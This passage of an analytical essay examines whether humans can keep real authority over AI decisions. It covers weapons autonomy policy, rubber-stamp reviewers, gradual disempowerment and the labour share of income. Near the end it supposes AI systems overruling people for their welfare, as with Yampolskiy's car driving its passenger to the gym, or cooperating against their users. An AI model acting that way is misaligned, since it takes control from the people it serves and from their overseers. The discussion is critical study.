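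The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot. A commander who decides where and when to activate a weapon, and against what kind of target, may already have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The main safeguard is that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them.

Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as long as the systems don't target humans. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

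### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known critique of such rules, examines 41 policies and identifies two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. In Green's words, this lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

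Green's conclusion is almost the opposite of Yampolskiy's. He wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate in the first place and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than leave the decision to the machine once the human has proved ineffective. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. Humans would exercise their authority when choosing the system instead of in each case, so they would have time to think and the delay would occur only once.

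The critique is persuasive about oversight as a way to catch errors, and the medical trials support it, but it is a weaker case against human decisions in general. Someone who loses a disability benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can reverse the decision, even if reviewers as a group make as many mistakes as they correct. Many of the algorithms Green had in mind were also crude. A much better AI would make fewer errors for people to miss, but it would also give them less reason to keep looking.

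In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the critique from policies to the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to the environmental claims that companies make to look greener than they are. The phrase came from engineering, where it described a loop in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. A human could monitor or take over the controller. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop. Information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and the phrase doesn't specify what the human did in between.

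They suggest asking who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. They also point out that the law can reward companies for being vague about the human's role. The EU's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved.

*Humanwashing* presents an argument but no new data, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. It also overstates one legal point, suggesting that the GDPR's right of access applies only to fully automated decisions. People can ask for their data however a decision was made. Automation mainly affects their right to information about the logic behind it. But this still gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal human, as the paper argues. It proposes surveying how often reviewers override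 AI and observing reviewers at work, either of which would be more useful than another argument about the phrase.

### Removing a person and keeping a signature

An organisation that no longer wants human judgement can openly automate the decision or keep someone to sign it. The machine's output determines the outcome either way, but the consequences for everyone else differ.

| | AI decides openly | AI decides, a person signs | A person decides with AI's help |
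|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the outcome | AI | AI | The person |
| Who appears to decide | AI | The person | The person |
| Who is likely to get the blame | The organisation | The person who signed | The person, with the organisation |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Yes, if the effects are serious | It should, but someone has to prove it | No |

The middle column is often the worst for the person affected. If an insurer openly lets a program refuse applications, an unsuccessful applicant knows what to challenge and can demand a human review. If an employee has signed the refusal, the applicant first has to show that the employee didn't really make the decision. The employee also takes the blame for a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

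Organisations can end up with this arrangement without intending to. Suppose a caseworker reviews 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes each. The AI gets faster, the office takes on more cases, and the caseworker now has 720 a day, or 40 seconds each. At some point the caseworker stopped deciding, but the job title, the form and the signature stayed the same, so no record shows when. Even if the workload never changes, a caseworker can stop deciding by approving recommendations out of habit.

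An agency could test for this by hiding errors among the recommendations, as employers might do with code reviewers. Reversing some recommendations at random, before any of them took effect, would be even more informative for legal purposes. If the caseworker followed the recommendations whether or not they had been reversed, the AI would be making the decisions.

A signature can still have some value, because the person who holds the power to refuse might use it one day. But a power can also become hard to use if it goes unused for long enough. In Britain, a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. The power still exists, but a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. The most likely future for many human overseers may be similar. They would keep a formal right to overrule an AI, but everyone would be shocked if they used it.

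### Weapons that react faster than people

The pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest in combat, where a delay can be fatal. If a missile appears over the horizon 28 kilometres from a ship and flies at 700 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds to stop it. An officer who needs ten seconds to assess each missile and authorise a shot can respond to only four, so if an enemy fires 20 at once, some will get through. A defence system that selects targets and fires by itself may stop them all. The American directive makes an exception for this situation.

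Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect this to spread from missile defence to combat in general. They describe four roles for people, each further from the fighting than the one before:

1. A human makes each decision with the machine's help.
2. The machine acts, and people supervise it or improve its strategy in slower simulations.
3. A human sets the place, time and limits of the operation, then activates the system.
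4. Humans study the records after the fighting has ended.

Feldman and colleagues base their explanation on a standard model of combat in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and tries to do so faster than the other. They compare two evenly matched AI systems to fighters who size each other up slowly but then strike by reflex, because stopping to think would give the opponent an opening. People might keep a role in the slower phase for a while, but Feldman and colleagues think it too will eventually become too fast and complex for them.

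Even the first role can become a formality. They imagine an aircraft that identifies itself as civilian but seems to be making a hostile approach. The system presents a ranked list of options, and the operator studies it carefully the first few times. If the top option keeps turning out to be correct, the operator starts choosing it automatically, especially under time pressure, and becomes a "rubber stamp".

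The paper relies on analogy and reports no experiments. It also generalises too quickly from individual shots to war as a whole. Stopping a missile takes seconds, but governments usually have days or months to decide whether to go to war and can easily spare another hour to think. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, officers prepare packages of automatic behaviour before each deployment, and the captain decides which to activate. This lets people who can't keep up with the fighting set its limits in advance.

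But advance control works only if people can still turn the system on and off when they want. Feldman and colleagues point out that some threats arrive so suddenly that a navy would have to activate its defences before hostilities began. An enemy might then exploit any attempt to switch them off. If both sides leave such systems running, a false alarm could start an exchange of fire that no government had chosen.

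Feldman and colleagues make this forecast "barring regulation through treaty", and they say that prohibition may be the better answer. But a treaty would be hard to enforce, because a single software setting may be all that separates a drone that waits for approval from one that doesn't. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect a change in software. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't changed the setting, or allow inspections that could reveal military secrets.

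### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any war or AI takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people can direct them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ruins its population's health and education also damages its own income and army.

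If AI can do the work that institutions now need people for, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose a means of resistance. Workers can strike, officials can leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. None of them needs formal authority to do this. Their power comes from being a bottleneck that institutions can't bypass without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues add that losing human influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in others. As companies depended less on human workers, they could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics. Governments that needed voters less might then relax the rules that kept people in economic decisions, while AI-made media changed what people thought was normal. Each step could be legal and profitable. They think humans could lose their influence permanently as a result.

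Pensioners are the best counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have great political influence and receive a large share of public spending, so votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old too, and human soldiers and officials still run the state that pays their pensions. No society has tested whether votes would protect people if hardly anyone's work were necessary.

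Restrepo's model shows how far economic dependence on people could fall without their wages collapsing. Once computing can do all valuable work, human labour is worth whatever computing it saves. In a simplified version, let C be the amount of computing in the economy, L the number of workers, a the computing needed to replace one worker, and A the output from each unit of computing. Then:

- Total output is A(C + aL).
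- Each worker's wage is Aa.
- Labour's share of income is aL/(C + aL).

The amount of computing, C, appears in the share but not in the wage. With 100 workers who could each be replaced by one unit of computing, the results are:

| Units of computing | Wage | Total output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 200A | 50% |
| 900 | A | 1,000A | 10% |
| 9,900 | A | 10,000A | 1% |

The workers in the last row earn as much as those in the first, but the economy has become 50 times larger and almost all the income goes to whoever owns the computers. If all the workers went on strike, output would fall by half in the first row but by only 1 per cent in the last.

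The same change would reduce the tax that governments collect from workers. If labour receives 60 per cent of national income and the government takes 30 per cent of that in tax, it collects 18 per cent of national income from workers. If labour's share fell to 1 per cent, the government would collect 0.3 per cent at the same tax rate. It would then depend on the owners of computing for revenue, which would give it a strong reason to listen to them.

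Restrepo's result assumes that computing can do everything of economic value and that its supply keeps growing. If customers insist on a human nurse or priest, that work stays scarce and its wages can rise with everyone else's income. The labour share also doesn't measure how wealth is distributed. If the labour share were zero but every citizen owned an equal part of the computing, people would live on dividends.

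### Ways to keep human authority

If the law requires every bank to employ a qualified person to hear appeals, no bank loses business to a rival that has dismissed that person. The appeals still cost money, but they don't put any bank at a disadvantage to its competitors. This is the most direct answer to the premise that whoever drops the human wins, and such rules already work for many other costs. For example, airlines don't compete by flying without a co-pilot, because regulators don't allow it.

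The reply assumes that regulators can reach every serious competitor, detect violations and make them expensive. Under the AI Act, a company that violates the oversight rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is therefore €30 million. If the company could gain €10 million by skipping real oversight, and the authorities caught one offender in 20, the expected fine would be at most €1.5 million. The authorities would have to catch at least one in three to cancel out the gain, and a larger share as faster AI increased the gain, because the fine would not rise with it.

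It also depends on regulators being able to recognise real oversight. A law that only requires a signature binds all competitors equally, but they can all comply by having someone sign without reading. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a European company competing in Asia may face rivals that have no such rule. Only a treaty could bind competing states in the way a regulator binds companies.

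The law doesn't require owners to be productive. A baby can inherit a factory, and a landlord can collect rent for decades without doing any useful work. People could likewise own the AI systems, receive the income and set general goals, while voters chose the government. Owners and voters decide so rarely that they would hardly slow a superintelligent economy. If humans keep any authority, ownership and voting look like a more stable basis for it than the approval of individual decisions.

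This assumes that courts, police and armies will keep enforcing people's rights when they no longer depend on human staff, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The landlord can collect rent because the state would evict a tenant who refused to pay. Ownership would also protect only those who own something. Votes are more evenly spread than property, but they have the same weakness as the caseworker's signature if AI systems write the options, supply the information and carry out the result.

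Owners and voters can compensate for some of their ignorance by using one expert to check another. Shareholders hire auditors, and voters listen to an opposition that wants to replace the government. People could use competing AI systems in the same way, provided the systems didn't share faults or cooperate against the people using them.

An aligned AI, one that reliably tries to do what people want, might keep asking for instructions even when it could decide faster by itself. The premise that it would discard a useless partner assumes that it values speed or efficiency more than the partner's wishes. A good lawyer doesn't overrule clients for knowing less law, and an AI could treat people similarly. It might even slow down to give them time to understand a decision.

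This assumes that developers can build such an AI and confirm that they have succeeded. It also assumes that the AI would face no serious competition from systems that don't wait, unless it was powerful enough to restrain them or a law did so. Whose direction the AI wants also matters, because one that faithfully obeyed its owner would preserve the owner's authority but might help to end everyone else's.

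Finally, an AI can care about people without wanting them to decide. Yampolskiy's self-driving car, for example, may well be right to take its passenger to the gym. An AI that aimed only at people's welfare would have a reason to overrule them whenever they were about to make a mistake, and a superintelligence would foresee many mistakes. People would keep their authority only if the AI also gave weight to their right to choose, even badly, as a surgeon does when a patient refuses an operation.
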